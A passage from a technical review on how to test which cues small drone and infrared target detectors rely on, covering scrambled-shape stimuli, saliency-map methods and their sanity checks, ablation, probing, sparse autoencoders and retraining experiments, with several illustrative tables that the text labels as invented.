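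| Silhouette and scrambled pieces | Arrangement of the parts | Area, contrast and most local edges |
| Scrambled pieces and blob | Thin parts and total length of edge | Area and contrast |
| Blob and empty background | Presence of a patch | Position and surroundings |

Unequal damage is easier to handle here than in the classifier studies. In the white-noise model, how well the best possible rule detects a known target depends only on the sum of the target's squared brightness differences from the background. The silhouette, scrambled pieces and blob have the same area and brightness, so they are equally detectable in principle on a uniform background.

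The outline needs higher contrast than the silhouette to be equally detectable, because it covers fewer pixels. For example, a drone 48 pixels wide, with a body of 16×16 pixels and four arms each 16 pixels long and 4 wide, covers 512 pixels, but a one-pixel-wide line around it covers only about 190. The outline's contrast therefore has to be √(512/190), or about 1.6, times the silhouette's.

No one appears to have published results for a small-target detector tested on all five stimuli. The detection rates below are invented for three hypothetical detectors tested on this 48-pixel drone, with the confidence threshold fixed in advance.

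| Stimulus | Detector P | Detector Q | Detector R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact drone | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Silhouette | 90% | 86% | 88% |
| Outline only | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| Scrambled pieces | 89% | 22% | 84% |
| Blob | 87% | 8% | 20% |
| Empty background | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Detector P detects almost anything with the right area and contrast. Detector Q loses 64 percentage points when the parts are rearranged, so it appears to depend on whole-object shape. Detector R loses only 4 points from rearrangement but another 64 when the pieces become a blob, so it needs thin parts or local edges but not their usual arrangement. A tester who compared only the intact drone with the blob would find large drops for both Q (83 points) and R (70 points), and might wrongly conclude that R uses the drone's shape.

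The outline condition is less decisive. Q and R find most of the outlines, so neither needs a filled surface. P's low rate fits a detector that averages brightness over an area. But if Q had also failed on outlines, that would not have shown that it ignores shape, because the outlines might have looked too unlike its training images.

Every stimulus appears in the same places, so the tester can compare results position by position. Suppose that at 200 positions, R finds only the silhouette at 14, only the scrambled pieces at 6, and both or neither at the other 180. The difference is 8 positions, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 8 points. Arrangement could therefore affect R slightly, but far less than it affects Q. Treating the two conditions as unrelated samples would widen the interval to about −3 to 11 points.

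The same data give a one-class version of the anagram score, which is the share of positions where the detector reports the silhouette but not the scrambled pieces. A detector that reports everything or nothing scores zero. R scores 14/200, or 7%. Q must score at least 64%, the difference between its two rates.

### New edges and lost detail

Scrambling always creates some new edges. At 12 pixels wide, the same drone has a 4×4 body and four arms that are 4 pixels long and 1 pixel wide, and its outline is 48 pixels long. A 3×3 grid separates the arms from the body. If none of the pieces touch after scrambling, the total edge length rises to 56 pixels, because each cut exposes the end of an arm and a pixel of the body. A grid that also cut the body into quarters could add another 16 pixels.

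Q's large loss might therefore come from the cuts rather than the new arrangement. The tester can check this by making the same cuts but leaving the parts in the right order, with gaps just wide enough to separate them, since wider gaps would also enlarge the drone. If Q still finds about 80% of these drones, the cuts alone do not explain the loss. If it finds only 25%, the scrambled condition provides little evidence about arrangement.

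R's high rate is ambiguous in a different way. Each piece of the scrambled drone is intact, so R may be responding to the body alone or to a single arm. The tester can find out by showing each part separately at the same brightness. Smaller parts are harder to detect, so the tester should also show a blob of the same area as each part.

As the target shrinks, the stimuli become nearly identical. In the 12-pixel drone, the arms are already as thin as the line used to draw the outline. The silhouette and the outline differ only in the four pixels at the centre of the body, so comparing them no longer separates the effect of surface from that of outline.

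The detectability formula shows whether the remaining difference is visible. If the drone differs from the sky by 30 grey levels and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the detectability of those four pixels is √4 × 30/3 = 20, so even this small difference is easy to see. If the drone is three times as far away, each new pixel averages a 3×3 block of the old ones. The centre of the body then spreads over four new pixels, each of which changes by only a ninth as much, and the detectability falls to 2.2. At that level, even the best possible rule would misidentify the picture about 13% of the time. Lens blur would raise that error rate.

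Noise can have the same effect at a larger size. If the 12-pixel drone differs from the trees by 10 levels and the trees have a standard deviation of 20, the detectability of the same four pixels is only 1.0, which means about 31% errors even if the leaves behave like white noise. A tester should calculate detectability for every pair of stimuli after blur, shrinking and preprocessing. When two stimuli are practically identical, their detection rates will be equal even if the detector uses shape.

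### Better detection with an edge mask

*Early detection of small-and medium-sized drones in complex environments* (Last, 2025) found that a drone detector's accuracy fell rapidly when drones covered only a small part of the image. Accuracy on these small drones improved significantly when the detector was applied to images masked with a Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm that marks thin lines where brightness changes sharply. The paper proposes running the drone detector on the original and masked images in parallel and taking the higher confidence, unless a general object detector recognises the object as a bird.

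The result shows that edge masking can help find distant drones, but not that the detector relied on edges when it processed the original images. The mask changes the input, and a detector can benefit from information it had not been using. The improvement could even mean that the detector had made too little use of edges before.

An edge mask can also change contrast. Suppose a drone's boundary has a brightness of 110 against a sky of 120. If the mask keeps the original brightness along edges and makes everything else black, the boundary differs from its background by 110 levels instead of 10. A detector that relied only on contrast could then find the drone more easily. But the mask also removes smooth clutter and keeps both the edges and their arrangement, so better detection could equally be due to the detector using shape.

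Running the detector twice can help simply because it gives a second chance to detect each drone. If each run misses 40% of drones and the misses are independent, counting a detection from either run leaves 16% missed. If each run also produces a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes, the combined rate is almost 4%. Real runs on the same scene would not be fully independent, so both changes would be smaller. A fair comparison would adjust the confidence threshold until the single-run and two-run systems had the same false-alarm rate.

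YOLO-FEDER FusionNet combines a YOLO drone detector with a network for finding camouflaged objects. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch describe how the camouflage network separates fine detail, such as edges, from smoother variation and uses edges to help reconstruct hidden objects. Their most promising version passes the separated features to the drone detector. Fewer misses with those features would show that the combined network benefits from them, but not which cues the plain YOLO detector uses, because it is a different network.

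A tester could check whether Last's original detector relied on edges by leaving the detector unchanged and altering the edges in its usual input, for example by softening the boundary of a 48-pixel drone while keeping its area and average contrast the same. If detection fell substantially, the detector would depend on sharp edges. Testing it on the scrambled pieces could then show whether their arrangement mattered too.

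## Attribution maps and internal features

Changing a detector's input and recording its output shows which changes matter, but not how the network computes the output. Someone with access to the network can look for the pixels that affected a detection and the internal signals that led to it. The most common tool is an attribution map, or saliency map, a heatmap of how much each part of the image mattered to one output.

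### D-RISE step by step

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, a method that needs only a detector's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records which parts tend to be visible when the detector still finds the object.

1. The tester chooses a detection to explain, consisting of a box and a class.
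2. A program draws a coarse grid, usually 16×16, and makes each cell visible with a probability of 0.5.
3. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crops it at a random offset so that the cells fall in different places each time.
4. It multiplies the image by this mask, which turns the hidden areas black, and runs the detector.
5. It scores every candidate box against the original detection and keeps the highest score.
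6. After about 5,000 masks, it adds the masks together, each weighted by its score.

The score in step 5 is

score = IoU × class similarity × objectness

Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities. Objectness is the detector's estimate that the box contains an object of any kind, and the program leaves it out for detectors that don't produce one. *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (2021) gives a normalised version of the sum in step 6:

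map value at a pixel = sum of (score × mask value at that pixel) / (number of masks × average mask value)

If every mask value were exactly 0 or 1, this would be the average score when the pixel is visible.

The score needs adjusting for a drone detector with only one class, because each list of class probabilities has one number and the cosine is always 1. If the detector has no objectness output either, the score is just the IoU, and a box with almost no confidence counts as much as one with high confidence. Multiplying the score by the confidence fixes this. The IoU term also lowers the score sharply when a small box shifts by a few pixels, even if its confidence stays the same.

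Petsiuk and colleagues used the general detector YOLOv3 on COCO to compare D-RISE with two methods designed for image classifiers. The gradient method measures how much the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the network's feature maps. The deletion test removes the highest-rated pixels first and tracks how quickly the detection disappears, while the insertion test adds those pixels first to an empty image.

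| Method | Peak inside the box | Peak inside the object | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |
| Gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |

The first two columns give higher scores to maps that highlight the object. But as Petsiuk and colleagues note, if a detector relies on context, an accurate map should highlight areas outside the object. Their maps for sinks were often brightest above the bounding box, where the tap is.

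D-RISE can also explain a box the detector did not report. In one example, YOLOv3 missed a backpack, but the map for the missing box highlighted the straps. If a detector missed a drone in front of trees, such a map could show whether any part of the drone still raised the score.

### When a mask cell is bigger than the target

D-RISE makes each mask by smoothly enlarging a coarse grid. With a 16×16 grid on a 640×640 image, each cell is 40 pixels wide, so the mask can change by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, across a 12-pixel drone. The mask therefore hides or reveals the drone's body and arms almost together, and the map can't separate the outline from the interior. Even if the score depended on a single pixel, in proportion to how visible it was, the map would show a blob about 58 pixels wide at half its peak value.

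In *G-CAME*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how D-RISE performs on small objects. They ran it with 4,000 masks on detections by YOLOX, another general detector. They called an object tiny if its box covered at most 0.5% of the image, or about 45×45 pixels. The map's peak fell inside the box for 86% of objects overall but only 12.7% of tiny ones. The share of the map's total value inside the box was 18.4% overall and 0.9% for tiny objects. A uniform map would put up to 0.5% there, so the maps for tiny objects were not much better than a uniform one. D-RISE also produced nearly identical maps for two neighbouring traffic lights.

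Nguyen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, G-CAME, which put 26.1% of the map's value inside the boxes of tiny objects. But G-CAME multiplies its maps by a bell curve centred on the detected object, which produces some of that concentration. D-RISE did better when they removed the highlighted pixels and measured the detector's confidence, which fell by 42.3% with D-RISE and 36.8% with G-CAME.

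Smaller cells give a sharper map, but the detector may fail on the masked images. A single pixel produces a blob about 1.4 cells wide, so distinguishing the drone's 4-pixel body from its arms requires cells of 2 or 3 pixels. Covering a 640×640 image with 2-pixel cells would take 102,400 cells, and hiding half of them at random would obscure the drone with speckle. Nguyen and colleagues warn that much smaller cells can prevent the detector from finding the object. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) found that for image classifiers, grids finer than about 12×12 needed more than 10,000 masks to avoid noisy maps.

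A tester can reduce both problems by masking only a small window around the drone. A 24×24 window with 2-pixel cells has 144 cells, fewer than the standard grid. The rest of the image stays visible, so the tester needs a second, coarse map to check whether the detector uses context. Petsiuk and colleagues took about 70 seconds to run 5,000 masks with YOLOv3. At that speed, 20,000 masks would take about 280 seconds per image, or almost 8 hours for 100 images.

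Black masks can also make the attribution map misleading. If the detector responds to dark patches, covering a dark drone with black leaves a dark patch in the same place, and the detector may still detect the drone. The drone's own pixels would then appear unimportant on the map. Filling the masked cells with nearby sky, including its noise, avoids this.

### Maps that resemble edge detection

An attribution map that traces a drone's outline may not be evidence that the detector uses edges. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared maps from several methods with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which is untrained and does not use the network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

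"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two checks. In the first, the tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back, and makes the map again. In the second, the tester trains a new network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original. If a map stays the same in either check, it can't explain what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3, one block of layers after another, to test whether its attribution maps would change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, did not. Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomised, even though their rank correlation with the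 original signed map had dropped to about zero almost immediately, so a person judging them by eye would have missed the change.

Convolution itself can produce the outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3×3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter outputs are positive. In a smooth region all nine usually have the same sign, so the map is flat. Near an edge the signs differ, so the map shows a line even if the filter's weights are random. The map would outline a drone against clear sky for the same reason.

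*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the checks to three general detectors and four gradient-based methods, using 15 COCO images for the weight test. The result depended more on the detector than on the method. With random weights, maps for SSD still looked like the output of an edge detector, and maps for Faster R-CNN showed checkerboard patterns. The paper is inconsistent about which combinations pass. It reports in one place that every method passes the weight test, but concludes elsewhere that only the detector EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests.

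For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an SSD detector on sonar images of debris, with random class labels and noise added to the box positions. A drone detector has only one class, so shuffling the labels would change nothing, and a tester would have to move the boxes to random places instead.

Passing the checks is only weak evidence that a map is accurate. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a single handwritten digit has nothing else to highlight, so a trained and a random network may give similar maps for good reason. They built tasks in which the right answer depended on one of two objects in the image, and Guided Backpropagation passed. The same problem arises with a lone drone in a clear sky, so the check is more informative on images with a bird or a twig beside the drone.

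D-RISE passes the weight test, since its maps became unintelligible when Petsiuk and colleagues randomised the detector's weights. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) runs the same test on a newer method. But even when a method passes, its maps show only where the important pixels are. The simple contrast program responds less when any part of the drone is hidden, so its map would cover the body and arms. The map of a detector that recognises the drone's shape might cover them too.

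Attribution studies of small-target networks are rare. *Dynamic High-frequency Convolution for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) shows maps for three infrared networks, DNANet, ILNet and SCTransNet. The maps highlight cloud edges, building contours and vegetation as well as the targets, and the paper concludes that fine background detail is important for detection. This would make sense for networks that compare a target with its surroundings. However, an edge detector would mark the same places, so the conclusion depends on whether randomising the networks' weights changes the maps. Bouwmans and colleagues mention another attribution tool, for a network that detects anomalies in each pixel's brightness over time. Its developers used the tool to confirm that brightness history mattered, a cue that single-image tests cannot detect.

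### Disabling and replacing parts of the network

A tester can check whether an internal signal affects the output by changing it and running the rest of the network as usual. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Ablation sets a component's output to zero, and activation patching replaces it with another activation, usually from a run on a different image.

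Patching works well with matched stimuli such as silhouettes and scrambled pieces. The hypothetical Detector Q found 86% of drone silhouettes but only 22% of scrambled ones. To patch it, the tester runs it on both versions at the same position, copies a few channels (the individual numbers in each feature-map cell) from the silhouette run into the scrambled run, and then runs the later layers. The results below are invented.

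| Channels copied into the scrambled run | Scrambled drones found |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 8 selected channels, from the silhouette | 70% |
| 8 random channels, from the silhouette | 25% |
| 8 selected channels, from a blob | 20% |

The selected channels restore (70 − 22)/(86 − 22), or 75%, of the lost detections, while random ones restore 5%. Q's output therefore depends on something in those channels that differs between the silhouette and the scrambled pieces. That could be the arrangement of the parts or the cut edges that scrambling adds. Copying the channels from a drone that has the same cuts but its parts in the right order would distinguish the two. The tester should select the channels at one set of positions and measure the effect at others, because the best 8 out of hundreds will look good partly by chance.

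Ablation is simpler, but setting a channel to zero may give later layers an input that never occurred in training. Replacing the channel with its average over empty backgrounds is less disruptive.

A component can seem unimportant when other components duplicate its function. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) set random groups of weights to zero in three trained general detectors: DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO (a detector, not the image model DINOv2). They used 100 random selections for each condition. They measured box quality with a variant of IoU and classification with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

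Removing half the targeted weights in DETR's encoder attention layers, which relate different parts of the image to one another, lowered box quality by 39 percentage points and classification by 29. The effect was about half as large in Deformable DETR and small in DINO. Removing 30% from any single block of DINO changed almost nothing, so disabling one block at a time might make all of them seem unimportant.

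The study by Hütten and colleagues can't show which cues these detectors use, because they damaged randomly chosen weights and tested on ordinary COCO images, without separating the results by object size. But it does show that damage can affect a detector's boxes and its classification differently. Damaging the layers that pass image information to DINO's decoder made its boxes worse and its classification slightly better.

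A tester can also alter whole feature-map levels. *Disentangle Object and Non-object Infrared Features via Language Guidance* (2026) reports that the coarsest level accounted for only about 7% and 11% of the objects in two infrared datasets. Disabling the finest level would probably stop a detector from finding 12-pixel drones whichever cue it used, because that level produces their boxes. Changing the coarse maps that feed into the finest one is more useful. The tester can replace them with maps from an image of the same drone in other surroundings. If detection falls, the detector was using context from the coarse maps.

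*Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing* (2025) similarly filters smooth variation out of the finer levels to improve detection, and average precision for small objects rises from 13.7 to 15.4. The filter makes fine detail more prominent, so the gain suggests that this detail helps with small objects. But the network is trained with the filter in place and can adapt to it, so the gain doesn't show what an unfiltered detector uses.

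No one seems to have published experiments that disable channels or levels in a detector and measure the effect on matched stimuli, for small or large targets.

### Reading shape from internal activity

Probing tests whether a network encodes a cue. The tester records the list of numbers h in the cells around each target and trains a simple classifier on it, for example

probability of an intact silhouette = logistic(w·h + b)

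where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If this probe tells silhouettes from scrambled pieces on new backgrounds 96% of the time, the arrangement of the parts is readable from h.

Training may have contributed little to this result. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that even networks with random weights turn images into useful representations. Training the same probe on a copy of the detector with randomised weights would test this. If that probe reaches 93%, most of the readable information comes from the image and the network's architecture.

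A probe may also recover information that the detector doesn't use. Suppose one number in h measures contrast, another measures how well the parts match a drone's layout, and the final layer computes confidence from 3 × contrast + 0 × layout. A probe could recover the layout number perfectly, but changing that number would not affect the confidence. Detector P, which found 90% of silhouettes and 89% of scrambled drones, could be a network of this kind.

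To test whether the detector uses the information, the tester can remove it:

new h = h − (w·h / w·w) × w

This removes the signal the probe detects while changing h as little as possible. If Q then finds far fewer silhouettes, and removing a random direction of similar strength has little effect, Q probably uses that signal. If Q's detections don't change, the same information may still be present in another form, which a second probe trained on the altered activity would reveal.

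### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the tester thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder searches without labels. It is a small network that turns each list of activations into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, then reconstructs the original from it. Researchers hope that each entry in the long list, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as a rotor or a dark patch. They usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats these names as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly considers a feature scientifically useful only if causal tests support its interpretation.

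A feature that is active in one part of an image may depend on other parts. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced feature activations in CLIP, a model trained on images and text, back to the image patches that caused them. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also required eyes and a nose. In a drone detector, a feature active at the drone's position might similarly depend on the empty sky around the drone.

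*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an aircraft classifier, is the closest work to drones. It builds on earlier work by vision researchers who call for controlled interventions on features as well as inspecting the images that activate them most. In a drone detector, a tester could set one feature to zero and compare the effect with zeroing a random feature. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can also change detections, so the tester should measure that effect separately.

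Features can also vary between training runs of the autoencoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features from different runs on DINOv2 and tested whether removing either member of a pair had the same effect. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Two features can look alike and still fail this test, so a tester who finds an "arm feature" in one run should repeat the ablation in another.

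Sparse-autoencoder studies of object detectors are hard to find, and none of this work concerns small targets.

### A mechanism that predicts a new failure

Internal evidence is most useful when it predicts a failure that the behavioural tests did not include. Petsiuk and colleagues came close to this by deliberately adding a shortcut to the training data. They put a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box in COCO and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On the original test images, average precision for hydrants fell by 11% in relative terms. The average D-RISE map for hydrants had a bright spot at the top-left corner, which suggests that a dot elsewhere could cause false detections. When they moved the dot onto the background, the detector reported a hydrant there. This was not a blind prediction, because they already knew about the dot.

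Detector R, a drone detector, appeared to need thin parts or local edges, so it can be expected to report twigs. Suppose patching shows that its detections depend on channels that respond to two opposite brightness steps 4 pixels apart, the width of an arm on the 48-pixel drone. R should then report poles 4 pixels wide but not poles 12 pixels wide. It should also begin to miss drones at half the distance, where the arms are 8 pixels wide, even though the drones look larger and their shape is clearer.

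Few people would expect the detector to do worse on larger drones, so this prediction is a strong test of the mechanism. The tester would record it, then render drones 96 pixels wide at the same contrast and run R on them. If R still found them, another part of the network would have to be handling the wider arms, and the proposed mechanism would be incomplete.

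## Retraining with different data or architecture

Tests on a finished detector can show that it reports shapeless blobs, but not what led it to do so. If training on small targets caused that behaviour, changing the training should change it. A tester can check this by training the same network several times on different images and running the same cue tests on each version.

### Five training sets for one network

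The tester keeps the architecture, number of images and training schedule fixed, and inserts rendered objects into the same background scenes, so the training sets differ only in those objects. The last column gives the result expected if training on small targets causes detectors to rely on contrast.

| Training set | Objects inserted | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12-pixel drones, nearly all dark, at the contrasts seen in field footage | Reports most blobs |
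| Contrast-balanced | The same drones, equally often at each contrast against every background | Finds fainter drones, still reports blobs |
| Polarity-randomised | Half the drones dark, half equally bright | Finds both, still reports blobs |
| Look-alike negatives | The original drones, plus birds and scrambled drones of matching size and contrast, not labelled as drones | Reports few blobs |
| Larger targets | 48-pixel drones, otherwise as in the original set | Reports few blobs |

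Balancing contrast and randomising polarity widen the range of contrasts that the detector accepts, but contrast remains just as good a cue because anything that stands out in the training images is still a drone. Adding look-alikes makes contrast a less reliable cue. The look-alikes used in training must differ from the test stimuli, since a detector trained to ignore discs may still report ellipses. The tester could train with birds and scrambled drones, then test with discs and with drones cut up in another way.

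Training on larger targets separates two explanations that the original set can't. The network may rely on contrast because the targets are small, or it may ignore shape at any size because nothing else in the images looks like a drone. To compare the detectors, the tester sets each one's confidence threshold so that it finds 90% of intact drones of the size it was trained on. If the detectors trained on 48-pixel drones then report 48-pixel blobs as often as the others report 12-pixel blobs, that refutes the hypothesis that small size is the cause. If adding look-alikes to the training images sharply reduces blob reports at both sizes, their absence was the cause. If adding them makes no difference, even though people can easily tell them from drones, the architecture becomes the most likely cause.

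A 48-pixel drone has more pixels and more visible detail than a 12-pixel one. To separate the two effects, the tester can also train a network on 12-pixel drones enlarged four times, which have the extra pixels but not the extra detail. If a network reports blobs as drones after training on the enlarged drones but not after training on real 48-pixel ones, the cause is missing detail rather than too few feature-map cells.

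Two training runs on identical images can produce different detectors, so each training set needs runs with several random seeds. If the share of blobs reported varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, five seeds per set give a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points for the difference between two sets. Testing each detector on thousands more blobs would not narrow the interval much, because the variation comes from the training.

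No one appears to have published this experiment for a small-target detector. The closest study used large objects, and its results suggest that detectors can come to rely on contrast and edges even when their training targets aren't small.

### When segmentation networks learned shape

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation*, Zhang and Mazurowski (2023) trained U-Nets, a common type of segmentation network, on artificial images of polygons 100 to 150 pixels across. In the first training set, each image held two polygons with random textures, and the target was the one with a particular shape. Other sets added easier cues by giving the target one of five textures reserved for targets, making it the only polygon in the image, or both.

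They then tested each network on images with the non-shape cues removed, on rotated or flipped images, and on images cut into a 4×4 grid and shuffled. The scores are pixel-level IoU.

| Usable cues in training | Unchanged | Other cues removed | Rotated or flipped | Shuffled | Shape index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.146 | 4.49 |
| Shape and texture | 0.990 | 0.288 | 0.900 | 0.641 | 1.24 |
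| Shape and being alone | 0.993 | 0.589 | 0.897 | 0.434 | 1.90 |
| All three | 0.999 | 0.398 | 0.976 | 0.812 | 1.22 |

All four networks scored almost perfectly on unchanged images. The first was the only one to keep its score when the other cues were removed, and the only one to fail when the target was rotated. Zhang and Mazurowski conclude that networks learn shape only when it is the sole usable cue. They found the same pattern with more complicated objects made of several textured parts.

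The setup in the third row resembles a drone in a clear sky. Given two polygons, that network generally marked both, which suggests that it had learned to find any object of about the right size. These polygons were roughly ten times as wide as the 12-pixel drone, so a network can fail to use shape even when the object covers plenty of pixels.

The shape index needs care. For each altered test set,

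drop = 1 − (IoU on altered images / IoU on unchanged images)

and the index is

shape index = (e^(drop when rotated) + e^(drop when shuffled)) / e^(drop when other cues are removed)

Zhang and Mazurowski take an index above 1 as a sign that shape matters more. But three equal drops give an index of 2, so 2 is the neutral value, and the network in the third row is close to it. The index also treats rotation as a change of shape, so a drone detector that recognised the body and arms at any angle would score as if it ignored shape.

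In a second experiment, Zhang and Mazurowski trained two U-Nets with the same number of parameters but different receptive fields, one up to 140 pixels wide and the other up to 210. They trained both on the shape-only images at 11 sizes from 160×160 to 480×480. The network with the wider field had the higher index at every size. The index fell suddenly once images exceeded about 382 pixels for the first network and 420 for the second, which they attribute to objects becoming larger than the receptive field. That can't be the whole explanation, because a field 1.5 times as wide should have moved the drop to about 573 pixels.

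A receptive field of 31 or 47 pixels easily covers a 12-pixel drone, so it is large enough for a detector to learn the shape of small targets. If the detector doesn't learn shape, the more likely reason is that contrast is usually available as an easier cue.

The study also covers real images, where networks with ordinary training had an index of 3.40 for breast MRI scans, 2.29 for fish and 2.65 for lung CT scans, all above the neutral value. These networks were therefore more sensitive to changes of shape than to noise or a change of scanner, species or illness, although those changes are milder than replacing every texture.

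One retraining method closely matches the look-alike set. The researchers cut targets into patches, shuffled them and pasted them back into the image as unlabelled objects. The index rose on all three datasets, to 4.00, 3.92 and 3.02. Some of that rise may only reflect training on shuffled targets, which are also part of the test. The score on ordinary fish test images fell from 0.998 to 0.865, perhaps because a pasted patch of fish skin looks just like the skin of a labelled fish. If the same thing happened to a drone detector, whole birds would be safer negatives than pieces of drone.

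### Infrared networks built around contrast or shape

Infrared researchers have tried to choose the cue through the architecture. ALCNet, from 2020, contains a fixed layer that computes local contrast at several scales. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a simpler version into LCAE-Net. For each pixel, their module takes the brightness and subtracts the average of two neighbours on opposite sides. It does this in four directions, then combines the results:

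weight = logistic(first × second + third × fourth)

In a uniform area, all four differences are zero and the weight is 0.5. On a small bright spot, all four are large and the weight approaches 1. The module then multiplies the network's early features by these weights.

In a cue test, reversing the polarity changes the sign of all four differences in the formula but not their products, so the module responds equally to dark and bright spots, even though its designers had bright targets in mind. The sum inside the brackets is 2Δ² for an isolated spot that differs from its background by Δ, but only Δ²/4 beside a straight edge of the same strength, so the module responds more strongly to isolated spots than to edges.

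LCAE-Net can still learn shape in its later layers, because it adds the unweighted features back in after the weighting. In one test image with two ships close together, it outlined both correctly, while most of the other networks split one ship in two. An accurate outline, like a well-fitting box, doesn't prove that a network relies on shape.

Bouwmans and colleagues describe ablation studies as the way to assess what each module contributes. The ablation for LCAE-Net covers the contrast module and a second module that combines feature channels.

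| Version | SIRST, IoU | NUDT-SIRST, IoU | IRSTD-1K, IoU | IRSTD-1K, false alarms per million pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 77.7% | 92.9% | 67.3% | 54.6 |
| Contrast module only | 78.8% | 93.7% | 68.3% | 35.2 |
| Channel module only | 78.5% | 93.1% | 68.7% | 31.0 |
| Both | 80.4% | 94.7% | 70.7% | 19.0 |

On its own, the contrast module raised IoU by about one point and the share of targets found from 94.7% to 96.6% on SIRST, from 98.8% to 99.0% on NUDT-SIRST and from 94.6% to 94.9% on IRSTD-1K. Judging by the exact percentages, the test sets contain 262, 945 and 297 targets, so the module found five, two and one more. Its clearest effect was to reduce false alarms on IRSTD-1K, but the channel module, which is unrelated to contrast, reduced them more.

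The gain also depends on the module's settings. Wang and colleagues tried 24 combinations of neighbour distance and weights, and the published result comes from the best one. On SIRST, 15 of the 24 scored below the 78.5% that the network reached without a contrast module.

ISNet, SRNet and a more recent network instead build in shape. ISNet has one module that extracts edges and another that combines features along rows and columns. The network in *Learning Contrast-Enhanced Shape-Biased Representations for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2024) starts with filters that respond to differences between a pixel and its neighbours, followed by filters that cover large areas. It is trained to reproduce the target's contour with the help of an edge map. Because this design combines contrast, edges and shape, even a large gain over other networks could come from any of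 the three.

Benchmarks don't consistently favour either approach. A 2026 comparison trained many networks, including ISNet and RDIAN, on the same mixtures of infrared video. RDIAN is built around brightness differences in several directions. On three test sets, ISNet had an mAP@50 of 13.7%, 45.9% and 36.4%, while RDIAN had 21.0%, 40.0% and 42.1%.

Even if one module consistently scored best, that would not show which cue it used. A module can improve the score by making training easier, by suppressing noise or by sharpening the predicted outline, which raises IoU without finding any more targets. A contrast module could even increase reliance on shape, if it marked likely target positions and later layers then used the shapes there. To find out which cue a module favors, a tester would have to run the silhouettes, scrambled pieces and blobs through versions of the detector with and without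 it.

### Birds in the training data, and data from elsewhere

*SimD3*, the synthetic drone dataset with birds, contains most of what the look-alike experiment needs. It has 85,566 images with only drones, 51,036 with only birds and 42,037 with both, and its smallest objects are about 5 pixels across. Eight of its 15 drone models carry a payload such as a parcel or a bag, so the outlines vary. It labels individual birds but not simulated flocks, so a developer can treat birds either as a separate class or as background.

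The published experiments don't isolate the effect of the birds in SimD3, because they include no detector trained on the same scenes without them. They do show how much architecture can affect accuracy. After training on SimD3 and a set of real images, YOLOv5m had an mAP@50 of 0.232 on LRDD, a real dataset it had not seen. A version with added attention modules, which reweight the feature maps, reached 0.379. Since SimD3 comes from a simulator, the same flights could be rendered with and without birds. A cue test on detectors trained on each version could show whether the birds change which cues a detector uses.

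Adding real infrared footage from other sources can lower a detector's performance, according to *Domain-Auxiliary Infrared Moving Small Target Detection by Learning to Overlook Domain Discrepancy* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Their main setup used 30% of one dataset to represent a new task with few examples and took the extra images from 70% of another. Several existing networks did worse with the extra images than without them, and one video network fell from first place to fifth in the comparison.

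They attribute the decline mainly to differences in background, and their method aims to reduce the network's association of targets with backgrounds. One part of the method combines a target's features with background features from the other dataset and trains the network to represent the target as it did before they were combined. That part alone raised mAP@50 from 36.2% to 38.2%, from 57.8% to 61.4% and from 53.1% to 55.2% on the three test sets. The full method reached 42.3%, 64.3% and 58.7%.

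These gains suggest that the original networks depended too much on context. Chen and colleagues also report that the network's internal focus moved from background features to target features. But they swapped features inside the network, where a "target" feature can contain information about the target's surroundings. They also did not test whether the improved network used contrast or shape.

A retraining experiment should replace objects within a fixed set of scenes rather than add footage. If a developer adds 10,000 frames with birds from another camera and the detector then reports fewer blobs, the change could be due to the birds, the camera or the new scenery.

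### Does more shape bias help?

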